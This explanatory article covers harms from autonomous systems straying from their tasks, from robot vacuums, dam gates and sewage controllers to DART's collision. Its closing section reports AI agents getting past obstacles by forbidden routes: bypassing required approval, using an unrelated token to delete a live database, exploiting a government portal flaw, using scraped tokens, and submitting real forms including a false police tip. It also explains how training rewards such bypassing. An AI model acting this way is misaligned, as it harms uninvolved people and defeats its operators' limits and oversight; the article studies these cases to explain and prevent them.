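# Secondary harms from autonomous systems that deviate from their assigned tasks

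## Deviation from a task and the harm it does to others

An autonomous system is a machine or program that works out its own actions towards a goal people have set and carries them out without asking at each step. Examples include robot vacuum cleaners, driverless cars, pump and reservoir controllers, and software agents that edit a company's files. These systems act on things that other people depend on, so their mistakes can do damage well outside the assigned task.

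An autonomous system's *assigned task* is what its operator gave it to do, including the limits the operator stated or plainly intended. People leave most of these limits unspoken. In an example from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning programs, someone who asks a robot to move a box also wants it to avoid breaking the vase in its path, scratching the furniture or bumping into anyone.

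A *deviation* is any action outside the assigned task, whether caused by a fault, a gap in the instructions or the machine's own workaround. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study a similar idea, boundary violation, in which an agent reaches further or does more than the user understood they had delegated. In one case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, to find cheap eggs nearby, but it bought a dozen on his card for about $31. The researchers found boundary violations in 261 of 695 incidents drawn from two public databases. The databases contain only reported failures, so these figures don't show how often boundary violations occur in ordinary use.

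*Secondary harm* is damage to people, property or systems that were not part of the task. Wang and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which Amazon's coding agent Kiro was assigned to fix a bug and took an Amazon cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours. The people who lost the service had never used the agent and could not stop it.

Economists would call this an externality, meaning harm to someone outside the transaction. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early list of research problems on accidents in machine learning, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) focus on preventing externalities, since nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes. They also argue that unplanned changes will be bad on average, because the world may already reflect what people prefer. This argument applies better to a furnished room than to a sewer system in a rainstorm,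 where leaving things alone also does harm.

### Harm on the task and harm off it

In 2016 a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and smeared the mess around the house as it finished its cleaning cycle. It was doing its assigned task, since the owner had asked it to run its brushes over that floor. The case appears in Oregon State University's *Negative Side Effects*, a public repository of such incidents in deployed products.

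*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, a 2021 survey by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the intended ones. It attributes them to models and objectives that leave out some aspects of the surroundings that the system's operation affects. These effects can occur even when the goal is proper. For example, driverless cars in Boston had instructions not to run into obstacles, and they came to a halt because the local seagulls would not move.

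A negative side effect can occur without any deviation, but Kiro deviated by breaking a rule that Amazon had already set. Amazon required two people to approve changes to live systems, and the agent made its change without their approval.

These cases call for different remedies. A checker that compared each of the vacuum's movements with a list of permitted ones would have passed them all. The vacuum needed a way to recognise the mess, or a goal that took account of it. Engineers applied a similar remedy to the Boston cars by programming them to edge forward and startle the birds. Better knowledge would have done little about Kiro, because the rule already existed. There was no barrier that could stop an agent with an engineer's access rights from breaking it.

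It is not always clear whether a harmful action is a deviation. One could say that the robot vacuum's owner plainly intended it to stop at dog mess, so smearing the mess was a deviation. A workable test is whether the operator had already permitted the action. By this test the vacuum did not deviate, because it had permission to drive over the floor, including any dirt on it. An agent that buys eggs when asked to find them does deviate, because the request did not include permission to buy.

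The subject here is harm that no one intended, as when a badly configured price-monitoring agent floods another company's server with requests. Deliberate attacks are excluded. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) divides harm by the operator's intent: a malicious operator deploys an agent for fraud or intrusion, while a benign one deploys it for a legitimate purpose and the agent causes harm the operator did not want. The paper counts harm from an agent that obeys an instruction planted on a web page as unintentional, because the operator is benign. That case still belongs with attacks, because someone intended the damage and a defence must account for an opponent who adapts.

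### Three routes out of the task

An autonomous system can deviate from its task because its model of the world is wrong or because its control logic is faulty. The *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a hazard analysis method for control systems, calls a controller's internal record of the thing it controls its process model, and the logic that uses this record to pick an action its control algorithm. The process model can be wrong because feedback is false, arrives late or never arrives, because the controller misinterprets or ignores correct feedback, or because the designers provided no feedback. For instance, the measured wheel speed of a landing aircraft may drop to zero for a moment while the anti-skid system works. An automatic brake controller that accepts this reading registers the aircraft as stopped and doesn't apply the brakes, although the aircraft is still rolling.

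The algorithm can also be at fault, often because it assumes that the previous command took effect. A system can deviate from its task without any component breaking. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a spacecraft computer that disabled the thrusters in the air although its software worked as designed. *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Sodhani, 2018) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot that has never encountered a plant, so it classes a new one as rubbish and throws it out.

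A machine can understand its situation accurately and reason soundly yet still do harm because its *specification*, the written or coded statement of its goal and of what must not happen on the way to it, is incomplete. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands on the quickest path, the robot will probably knock it over. Omitting the vase from the goal in effect sets its value at zero, so even a tiny gain on the task outweighs breaking it. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could still damage electrical sockets, walls and anything else nobody thought to list.

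Amodei and colleagues also give a way to tell this error from the robot's mistake about the plant. A system with the wrong objective would cause harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. The robot had the right objective, so it would have behaved correctly if its beliefs had been accurate.

When a missing permission, a locked file or a required signature blocks its goal, an autonomous system may reach the goal by a path that the operator had closed. Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and used it to bypass the sign-off. A software agent can deviate in this way because it plans its own steps, unlike a float switch, which has no alternative steps to choose from. This route to deviation may also combine with others, as it did with Kiro, which could not have made its change alone if somebody had given it narrower access.

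### What distinguishes one side effect from another

Saisubramanian and colleagues sort negative side effects by seven characteristics. Most of the examples below are theirs.

| Characteristic | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | From mild to safety-critical | A car that splashes pedestrians is a nuisance; a car that misses a construction worker's hand signals is a danger |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone can undo the effect | Repainting removes marks from a wall; nothing restores a broken vase |
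| Avoidability | Whether the machine can do the task without it | Every road to the destination has puddles |
| Frequency | Common or rare, depending on the setting | A robot that pushes a box across rugs dirties them often where rugs cover most of the floor |
| Stochasticity | Certain or only probable under the same conditions | A robot that slips while pushing a box scratches the wall in one slip out of five |
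| Observability | Whether the machine can detect the effect | A robot's camera picks up the scratch, but nothing in its model marks a scratch as bad |
| Exclusivity | Whether the effect prevents the task | A vacuum that caught a sleeping woman's hair could not finish its cycle; the one that smeared faeces did |

A harm is likely to go unnoticed for longer when the machine still completes its task. When a robot vacuum caught a person's hair in South Korea in February 2015, the machine stopped and the fire department came. Oregon State University also describes vacuums that chip paint from the bottoms of doors but finish cleaning, so anyone who checks only the floor finds nothing wrong. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that designers have difficulty identifying such effects in advance. Testing in one setting may not reveal them either, since the problem with hair emerged only after the product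 reached Asia.

Avoiding a harm can require a trade-off that engineering alone cannot settle. If every route has puddles, someone has to decide how much delay to accept to keep pedestrians dry. Saisubramanian and colleagues would settle such trade-offs by asking users how much they will tolerate. That is an awkward answer for secondary harm, because the harm falls on the pedestrian rather than the user being asked.

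### A sewage pumping station

Many newer controllers learn their behaviour from a numerical score, a method called reinforcement learning. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes the standard model. The system can be in any of a set of situations, called *states*, and has a set of *actions* to choose from. For each action in a given state, it receives a number called the *reward*, and a rule gives the probability of each next state. A *policy* is the controller's way of choosing an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward over time.

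In *Data-driven Predictive Energy Optimization in a Wastewater Pumping Station*, Filipe, Bessa and colleagues (2019) built such a controller for a treatment plant in Lisbon. Its state consists of the tank level, the current inflow rate, a 40-minute inflow forecast, and each pump's status and setting. Its policy, a small neural network, sets the pumps' power, and its reward depends on tank level and electricity use.

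A hypothetical sewage station has a tank that holds 1,000 cubic metres, with a working limit of 900. Sewage flows in at 200 cubic metres an hour in dry weather and 400 in a storm. The pumps can send at most 300 an hour to treatment, and a relief gate can discharge untreated sewage to a river. The assigned task is to keep the tank below its limit by pumping to treatment. The operator clearly intends the gate for storms that would otherwise push the tank past that limit.

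In dry weather the pumps remove 100 cubic metres an hour more than flows in, and the station never needs the gate. In a storm the tank gains 100 cubic metres an hour. If it holds 500 cubic metres when the storm begins, it reaches its limit after four hours and overflows after five, so welding the gate shut would not solve the problem.

Suppose now that the designer rewards only a low tank, and the controller loses one point for every cubic metre left at the end of each hour:

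reward = −(volume at the start + inflow − amount pumped − amount released)

A cubic metre released into the river raises the reward as much as one pumped to treatment, so the highest score comes from using both outlets until the tank is empty. On a dry day with 500 cubic metres in the tank, the pumps alone leave 400 after an hour, for a reward of −400. If the gate also releases 400 in that hour, the reward rises to zero. The best-scoring policy therefore puts 400 cubic metres of raw sewage into the river within an hour, although the pumps alone would have emptied the tank in five. In an eight-hour storm with the same starting level, keeping the tank from rising above 900 cubic metres requires releasing 400, while the policy that keeps the tank empty releases 1,300.

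Adding a seemingly harmless charge for electricity to the reward makes matters worse. When the tank is empty in dry weather, running the pumps and opening the gate earn equal reward, so any charge for running the pumps makes opening the gate more rewarding. The system then sends the whole dry-weather inflow, 4,800 cubic metres a day, to the river.

This controller's goal is incomplete, but its readings are accurate and it has bypassed no rule. A false reading or a bypassed rule could open the same gate. A level sensor stuck at 950 would lead even a well-specified controller to release sewage from a half-empty tank. A software agent that needs an operator's approval for each release might find and use a maintenance command that opens the gate without it. The river receives the same sewage in each case, but a better reward would fix only the incomplete goal.

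Designers of real and simulated water systems do include what the low-tank reward omits. At the Lisbon station, a level above 7.2 metres sets off an alarm and diverts part of the incoming sewage past some of the treatment stages. The learned controller cannot order that diversion, and its reward for the tank level is +3 inside the permitted range and −600 outside it. The weight given to tank level relative to energy still strongly affects how often sewage skips part of its treatment. In a simulated test on 90 days of the station's records, a version that gave priority to the tank level set off about 5 alarms and used 2.7% less energy than the existing rules. A version that gave priority to energy used 16.7% less but set off about 39 alarms. Both set off far fewer alarms than the existing rules, which set off 1,671.

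Other designs also penalise effects outside the main task. *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a collection of test problems, includes a dam-control problem whose reward has a separate penalty for releasing more water than the day's demand. In *pystorms* (2021), a simulator for stormwater control, the main goal of one scenario is to keep basin depths steady, but the scenario also penalises flooding and excessive outflow.

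In *From Rule-based to Agentic*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents control of seven pumps in a simulated sewer network modelled on a real one in eastern China. The real stations switch each pump on at one water level and off at a lower one. Over ten rainstorms, the agents cut the combined volume of flooding and sewer overflow by 69% to 91% compared with those rules. Because the score is the sum of the two volumes, a controller can't improve its score by moving water from a street into a river. The score also counts a cubic metre as equally bad in either place, which the people living on the street and those downstream may not accept.

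## Faults in sensing and control logic

Investigators have traced two accidents to false measurements or programming mistakes. A dam in Canada released a flood onto people fishing below it, and a NASA spacecraft hit the satellite it was sent to inspect.

### The gate at Cleveland Dam

Cleveland Dam in North Vancouver, owned by the regional authority Metro Vancouver, holds back a reservoir of drinking water for the region. Surplus water goes over a spillway into the Capilano River, and a single steel gate, 21 metres wide and 7 metres tall, controls the flow.

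The gate is a drum gate, a hollow steel drum hinged along one side that floats in a chamber of water. Filling the chamber lifts the drum and closes the spillway, and draining it lowers the drum so that the reservoir pours over the top. The Association of State Dam Safety Officials, in *Drum gates are complex mechanical systems that must be carefully operated*, lists eight incidents with such gates, and in most of them a gate dropped when it should have stayed up. At Guernsey Dam in Wyoming in 1986, rubbish left by a painting contractor blocked a drain inside the drum, so the drum took on water and partly sank. At Rock Creek Dam in California in 2016, storm debris clogged the screen in front of the chamber's intake, and both gates fell fully open although no equipment had malfunctioned. A gate that sinks when it loses its water supply keeps the reservoir from overtopping the dam, but it releases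 the water onto anyone downstream.

A control program normally ran the gate at Cleveland Dam. According to the Association of State Dam Safety Officials' case study *Cleveland Dam (British Columbia, 2020)*, the program raised and lowered the gate as inflow to the reservoir varied, to hold either the reservoir level or the river's flow steady. In the wetter months the gate moved almost continuously. The program was conventional automation that followed rules people had written and did not revise them from experience.

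The gate had already opened unexpectedly in 2001, trapping four fishermen in the river. Metro Vancouver then replaced the mechanical controls with an electronic automated system on a consultant's advice. After another unexpected release in June 2002, it installed a river gauge below the dam, duplicate instruments for the reservoir level and gate position, internal alarms to alert staff, and more cameras and warning signs. It also wrote lockout procedures to protect its own workers in the river channel. It considered a public warning system but decided against one, citing technical challenges, so anglers still had to rely on the signs and what they could hear.

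On 1 October 2020, staff were doing maintenance on the gate and its controls when, shortly before 1:40 p.m., the gate began to drop. A gauge just downstream recorded the flow rising from 50 to 325 cubic metres a second and the river rising from 1.8 to 4 metres. The water swept at least five people downstream and killed two of them, a father and son. Others swam to shore or climbed the canyon wall, and rescuers took some off a sandbar.

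Metro Vancouver's internal investigation blamed human error in programming the gate's control system, and the authority dismissed three employees. The case study does not describe the faulty instruction, so outsiders cannot tell whether a simple check would have caught it. The finding also comes from the dam's owner, and it explains the gate's movement better than it explains the deaths, which also occurred because people were in the channel and had no warning.

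Safety reviews in 2009 and 2016 had both recommended an audible public alarm, as CTV News reported in *Most recent reports show Metro Vancouver fell behind safety recommendations for Cleveland* (2021). Metro Vancouver replied that such recommendations often take years to carry out. In spring 2021 it installed temporary public alarms and an emergency override for the gate. A permanent system of sirens, lights and a visible river gauge is due in 2027, according to Metro Vancouver's *Cleveland Dam Safety Enhancements Program*. The alarms do not sound for heavy rain or snowmelt. This restriction matters because the gate moves so often, and people would soon learn to ignore a siren that went off with every storm.

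### DART's collision with its target

NASA launched DART, the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, on 15 April 2005. The spacecraft had to find an old military communications satellite called MUBLCOM and manoeuvre around it without help from the ground, so its designers gave it no means of receiving commands. Most of its software was a timed sequence of fixed commands carried over from the Pegasus rocket, and it did not learn. NASA withheld the full accident report because of export controls, and the main public account is its summary, *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*.

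The trouble began in DART's navigation software, which kept a running estimate of the craft's position and speed and compared it with sensor measurements. If the two differed too much, the software threw out the estimate and started again from the main GPS receiver's measurements. That receiver's velocity reading was wrong by about 0.6 metres a second. Each restart fed the error back into the estimate, which drifted until it triggered another restart. The cycle repeated about every three minutes throughout the mission.

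An error of that size need not have caused endless resets. A setting called the *gain* determined how strongly a new measurement corrected the running estimate. A simplified calculation shows why it mattered. Suppose the velocity error stays at 0.6 metres a second and the software corrects its position once a second against an accurate measurement. Then, in metres:

new position error = (1 − gain) × (old position error + 0.6)

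Consider a spacecraft whose velocity measurement is off by 0.6 metres per second, as DART's was, and whose software resets when the position error reaches 50 metres. The other figures in this example are invented. With a gain of 0.1, the error levels off at 5.4 metres and the software never resets. With a gain of 0.01, the error climbs towards 59 metres, and the software resets after about three minutes. The reset corrects the position but restores the bad velocity, so the error grows again. DART's gain was also so low that its estimate could not settle after the first reset.

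Engineers had lowered the gain shortly before launch because, after they fixed a missing unit conversion in their simulator, the simulations favoured a lower setting. But the simulator still modelled the GPS receiver's velocity measurements as perfect, so it could not reveal the cycle of resets. Under pressure to keep the launch date, the team did not test the new setting on the flight hardware and software. Investigators who later reviewed the pre-flight test data found that the original gain would have broken the cycle.

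The receiver's error was a known bug, but nobody had installed the fix. A poorly documented change had made the reset logic use the receiver's velocity reading, while most of the team believed the software ignored that reading. Export rules had also made it hard for DART's American builder to talk freely with the British company that supplied the receiver, according to the chief investigator, Scott Croomes (SpaceNews, 2006).

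Because of the false positions, DART's guidance system repeatedly fired the thrusters to correct partly imaginary errors in its path, using up the nitrogen gas it needed for manoeuvres. Ground staff could see that it was using far too much gas and that the mission would probably end early, but they had no way to intervene.

DART also carried a laser sensor, which supplied only the direction of the MUBLCOM satellite between 500 and 200 metres away and could also supply its distance inside 200 metres. To switch on the distance measurement, DART had to pass through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind the satellite. It missed the sphere by less than 2 metres. From then on it had an increasingly accurate direction but no reliable distance, so it lined up with the satellite and continued towards it.

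DART's collision-avoidance routine activated 1 minute and 23 seconds before impact but failed to prevent the collision because it used the same inaccurate navigation data as the guidance system. When DART struck MUBLCOM at 1.5 metres a second, that data placed it 130 metres away and retreating at 0.3 metres a second. DART did not detect the collision. It began its planned departure 3 minutes and 49 seconds later because it calculated that its fuel had run out, although about 30% remained.

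The investigators concluded that removing any one of the immediate causes would have prevented the DART accident. Several of those causes had a common origin in the team's failure analysis, which had covered the complete loss of navigation components but not components that kept working badly. A GPS receiver that is wrong by 0.6 metres a second still appears to work, so the fault is harder to notice than a complete failure. The design requirements allowed errors of up to 2 metres a second, which the software could not handle. Among other changes, the board recommended that future craft of this kind have a collision sensor independent of their main navigation.

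### What decides the size of the damage

The harm depends less on how many things go wrong than on how much energy or material the machine can release, who is within reach, how long they have to react, and whether anyone can undo the effect. DART had many faults and did almost no damage, while the known fault at Cleveland Dam was a programming error and two people died.

DART, which weighed 362 kilograms, hit MUBLCOM at 1.5 metres a second with about 400 joules of energy, roughly that of a 10-kilogram weight dropped from 4 metres. Both craft were travelling around the Earth at several kilometres a second, but in nearly the same direction, so the energy of the collision depended only on the small difference in their speeds. It grows with the square of that difference, so a collision at 15 metres a second would have been a hundred times as energetic. The gate at Cleveland Dam added about 275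 tonnes of water to the river every second. The reservoir holds about 75 million cubic metres when full, and an hour at the peak flow would have drained less than 2% of that. A machine can therefore kill someone by releasing a small part of what it holds, if it releases it quickly.

The harm a release causes depends on who is downstream as well as on how much water is let out. In 1941 at least one drum gate at Hoover Dam dropped for unexplained reasons and released an estimated 1,080 cubic metres a second, more than three times the peak at Cleveland Dam, but injured no one. Of the eight drum-gate incidents that the dam safety association lists, only the one at Cleveland Dam in 2020 killed anyone. The first autumn rain had just brought salmon into the Capilano, and a local tackle-shop owner told North Shore News, in *Spillway gate to remain locked while investigators probe dam tragedy*, that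 this was the busiest fishing week on the river. Parts of the river also run between near-vertical canyon walls, where people cannot step back from rising water. A controller that tracks only water levels and gate positions has no information about these conditions, even though they could determine whether a gate movement is harmless or deadly.

A slower rise in water can give people time to escape even a large release. One of two drum gates at Cresta Dam in California failed on the Fourth of July weekend in 1997, when people were out on the river. The flow rose from a daily average of about 2 cubic metres a second to more than 425, a higher peak than at Cleveland Dam, and the water a mile downstream rose 4.1 metres. Helicopters had to rescue two people, but nobody was hurt. The rise took 40 minutes, or about 10 centimetres a minute. A hiker on the Capilano described the river deepening by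 3 metres in three or four minutes, which would be at least seven times as fast. The two rivers differ in other ways, so speed may not fully explain the different outcomes, but accounts from the Capilano suggest that it mattered. Five anglers near the hiker heard the roar upstream and scrambled clear, but he feared for others around the next bend, who would not have had that warning. Another group, near the highway bridge, had less than a minute to run up the bank.

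Time helps only those who can act on it, and DART's ground crew had no way to send a command.

MUBLCOM returned to operation after an automatic reset and seemed to have suffered no significant damage, although the impact had shifted its orbit by 5.5 to 9.5 kilometres, according to Flight International. DART could not recover the gas it had wasted, and the $110 million mission met none of its 14 objectives for close-range work. That loss fell on the people who had chosen to run the experiment, whereas the irreversible loss at Cleveland Dam fell on a family that had no part in running the gate.

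### The flood at West Point

In the early hours of 9 February 2017, a power failure started a chain of events that flooded West Point, Seattle's main wastewater plant, which treats sewage and stormwater together. The plant was running at maximum capacity in a storm at the time. *Executive Summary* (Kelly, 2017), an early account of the investigation for the plant's owner, King County, describes the events almost minute by minute.

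At 2:12 a.m. the failure cut power to two of the four pumps that push treated water out through a pipe under Puget Sound. The other two shut down two minutes later, and operators could not restart them because their outlet valves would not open. King County's *Independent Assessment of the West Point Treatment Plant* (2017), a presentation of a later review, explains that the hydraulic controls for all these valves had no backup power. Water rose in the chamber that feeds the pumps, tripping a float switch at 2:15, and gates closed to stop the inflow. The switch and gates worked correctly, but closing the gates left the large settling tanks upstream with no outlet.

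The pumps at the front of the plant kept filling those tanks. More float switches should have shut the pumps off once the water came within a foot of the overflow point. The float in each switch was a steel ball on a rod inside a pipe, and investigators found the rods so bent that the balls would have rubbed against the pipe wall. The floats apparently could not rise freely, so the pumps never got the signal to stop. The tanks overflowed at 2:25 into passages full of electrical and mechanical equipment.

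Unlike DART's collision avoidance, these switches acted independently of the plant's main control system, with their own wiring and battery power. This independence did not help because their sensing parts had failed.

Operators stopped the inlet pumps by hand just after 3:00. Water then backed up at the entrance to the plant, where another set of floats worked and opened an emergency gate to Puget Sound. The flooding stopped at 3:05.

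The bent rods were only partly to blame for the sewage in Puget Sound. Once the outlet pumps had stopped, working floats would have shut off the inlet pumps, and the same emergency gate would have opened about 40 minutes sooner, so some untreated water would have reached the Sound either way. But because the floats failed, the plant also flooded, and it treated sewage less well for months after the storm.

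West Point can take in 440 million gallons a day, or about 1,150 cubic metres a minute, so the tanks had little room to spare once their outlet closed. Kelly put the discharge through the emergency outfall at more than 180 million gallons, about 680,000 cubic metres. Stormwater's *When the Treatment Plant Stops Working* (2017) reports that the discharge lasted 19 hours and that about a tenth of it was raw sewage. Environmental Protection's *Seattle Wastewater Plant Flood Report Calls for Emergency Training* (2017) puts it higher, at 235 million gallons, and reports $57 million in damage. Even the lower figure far exceeds what the Capilano received in the first few minutes, but the water went out through a marine outfall instead of down a canyon full of anglers. The people in immediate danger were the crew working around the plant at night, and protecting them was one of the operators' main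 concerns.

The operators had 13 minutes between the power failure and the first overflow, and within two minutes they had taken manual control of the inlet pumps. They left the pumps running for another 49 minutes, partly to keep untreated sewage out of Puget Sound for as long as possible and partly because they did not know the plant was flooding. The plant set off 2,315 alarms in 51 minutes, in no order of priority, and none of its automatic systems indicated the flooding. The independent review concluded that the operators had done everything anyone could reasonably expect of them, and it called for guidelines on when to let sewage bypass the plant.

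In October 2017, a storm pump at a sewage treatment works in Crawley, England, started although there had been no substantial rain. It filled a storm tank for 21 hours without anyone noticing, The Independent reported from the court case. Sewage then spilled into the Gatwick Stream and the River Mole. Investigators found almost 1,400 dead fish, and according to Smart Water Magazine the Environment Agency believed that many more had died. Thames Water (2023), which runs the works, admitted that the pump had run with no operational need and was fined more than £3.3 million. It has since installed a monitor that alerts staff when the storm lagoon is filling, which might have given them most of a day to switch off the pump in 2017.

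The flood at West Point lasted 40 minutes. King County finished the critical repairs in April 2017, and the plant fully met its environmental permits again in May. The county could not retrieve the untreated water from Puget Sound, and over the next two years it tested the seabed and the tissues of clams, crabs and other marine life for contamination. Its last report on the effects, listed in King County's *Public engagement*, came out in June 2022, more than five years after the flood.

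## Software agents that work around an obstacle

A software agent can usually try another method when its first attempt fails, unlike the gates and pumps in these accidents. In 2026, agents doing routine work erased a small company's database and broke into an Australian government website after something blocked them.

### Why an obstacle leads to a deviation

These agents run on language models, which are programs trained to continue a text. A language model alone can only write, so developers place it inside a second program that supplies instructions stating the goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the second program carries it out and returns the result as text. The model then processes everything so far and writes the next request. This repeats until the model writes a final answer or reaches a limit on time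 or cost.

Many tools also need credentials, such as passwords or tokens. A *token* is a string of characters that a server accepts as proof of permission. The server checks whether the token is valid and what it allows, but it cannot check whether the token's owner meant it for this agent or this job. A token left in a file therefore works for any agent that can read the file.

When an agent meets an obstacle, the model receives only text, such as an error message or a refusal. The agent keeps running, with the same goal in its instructions. An employee who reads "access denied" might ask a manager, but many agents run with nobody available to ask. If a forbidden workaround is technically possible, only the model's own tendencies keep the agent from using it.

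Training can strengthen an agent's tendency to take forbidden routes around an obstacle. Suppose training awards one point for a finished task and nothing for an unfinished one, and an agent has run out of permitted routes. Stopping earns 0, while a forbidden route that works three times in ten earns 0.3 on average, so the agent learns to take it. A penalty helps only if graders notice the violation. If they deduct a point for each violation they catch, but catch only one in five, the forbidden route still earns 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 on average, which beats stopping. Awarding 0.2 for stopping and reporting the problem would make that the better option, but it would also teach the agent to give up on any permitted route with less than a 20% chance of success.

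Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is fixing or removing training environments that encourage Claude to get around restrictions, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The company also said that many of the incidents it found began with unclear or impossible tasks. When a task is impossible, every permitted route fails, so an agent that keeps trying has only forbidden ones left. This supports the explanation that training and task design can lead agents to bypass restrictions, though it doesn't establish what caused any single case.

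### PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that rental businesses, mostly car rental companies, use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on 24 April 2026. The agent had a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the service where developers test changes.

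There it ran into a credential mismatch. According to a summary of Crane's account on bubbles.town, the agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a block of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Deleting a volume required a token, which the agent searched for and found in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had the token for adding and removing web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting the live service's storage. Railway asked for no confirmation. A single command erased the live database in nine seconds, along with the volume's backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume.

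The harm spread to PocketOS's customers, who had no part in the coding work. Some of them cannot operate without the software, Crane explained in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's AI incident database entry *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup, so rental companies went into a weekend without recent reservations and customer sign-ups. Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that Railway later recovered the lost data from its off-site disaster backups. This was possible because those copies were outside the volume that the agent deleted.

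The damage was obvious, and Crane published his account the next day. The "confession" in his title is the agent's reply when he asked why it had deleted the data. That reply is weak evidence about the cause. A language model produces explanations of its earlier actions the same way it produces any other text, and an explanation can be fluent and contrite without describing what led to the command. The sequence of actions is more informative: the agent ran into a login problem, searched for a token, and deleted the data without being asked to.

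### Australia's Medicare statistics

Two months later, an OpenAI agent entered a website belonging to a government with no connection to its work. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. The model's task was to answer research questions from published statistics. One question concerned government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria, according to the company statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

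The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra (18 June in California). This timeline comes from government emails and messages described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The portal refused some of the agent's requests. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had found a way around these blocks.

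The agent got around the obstacle by using a flaw that let it run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read internal files and settings and wrote a small test file. OpenAI said the agent did all this while still looking for the spending figures.

Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not detect the intrusion. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, a more serious incident that led OpenAI to review billions of earlier runs. It found the Medicare intrusion only through that review. Its security team had recorded the case by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, but the company did not email Services Australia until 10 September, 29 days later. It sent the email to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of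 the intrusion nine days after the email arrived.

In *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, Smalley and Greig (2026) report that OpenAI said it had waited because it wanted to give the government a full account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Despite the extra month, its first notice was inaccurate. In the September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to credentials, but its public statement 18 days later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The correction matters to the agency because anyone holding a credential can keep using it until someone replaces it.

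The Medicare portal held only aggregated figures, and neither OpenAI nor the government found that the agent had accessed anyone's medical records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Acting Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor. Most of the burden fell on public servants, who had to confirm the flaw, secure the server, and staff a taskforce and a forensic investigation. The minister responsible also asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected platform.

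Marles described the agents' visits to three other Australian sites as entirely normal. But OpenAI later reported that in one of these visits, its agents had found an exposed access key and used it to query a Victorian health reporting system. OpenAI could not say how much of that information the state had meant to make publicly accessible.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and set out its changes. It blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned, where agents now work from stored copies of web pages. An agent that fails to find an answer in a stored copy therefore cannot break into the server that the page came from. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, and says the new system would have alerted staff to the Medicare activity. It paused training and evaluation with tools for its most capable models.

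Most of the agent activity that OpenAI had reviewed by late September involved routine research on public web pages, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026). Agents doing this research are drawn to government sites because the sites are authoritative sources of public information. An agent given a harmless question can therefore still cause harm while searching for the answer.

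### Anthropic's review of its own tests

On 9 October, Anthropic published a set of smaller cases from its evaluations and its staff's use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four types: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, reaching data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to get around a tool's limits. KSAT's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company as calling most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. The table gives examples that Search Engine Journal describes.

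| Where Claude was working | Obstacle | What Claude did |
|---|---|---|
| A university's public analysis tool | The tool returned an error | Found a flaw in a script on the server and used it to run commands and finish the calculation |
| A practice copy of a government form | The copy failed to load, or Claude closed it by accident | Submitted the real form |
| A local government's property map | The data cost money | Took working tokens from the map's settings file and queried the server directly |
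| A state agency's public dashboard | Database queries cost money | Queried the database with a token that the dashboard gives every visitor |
| Anthropic's own tool for fetching web pages | The tool limited the length of requests | Used free link shorteners to get under the limit |

In the dashboard case, the agency's system gave Claude a valid token, as it does every visitor, and accepted the queries, so Claude did not break in. The only barrier was the agency's expectation that people would pay for direct access, which the software did not enforce. An agent that treats every request the server accepts as permitted will cross many such boundaries.

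Claude submitted some forms by mistake rather than to work around an obstacle. In one evaluation, Anthropic told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to stop before the final submission of a form. The model submitted forms several times because it wrongly expected another confirmation page. The aircraft brake controller that registers a rolling plane as stopped makes a similar error.

The best-known case also involved Haiku 4.5. An automated process had the model invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, one of the pages was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's tip form as someone who remembered seeing a person matching the description near a street named on the page, although the page described no suspect. It left the optional name and contact fields blank and submitted the form.

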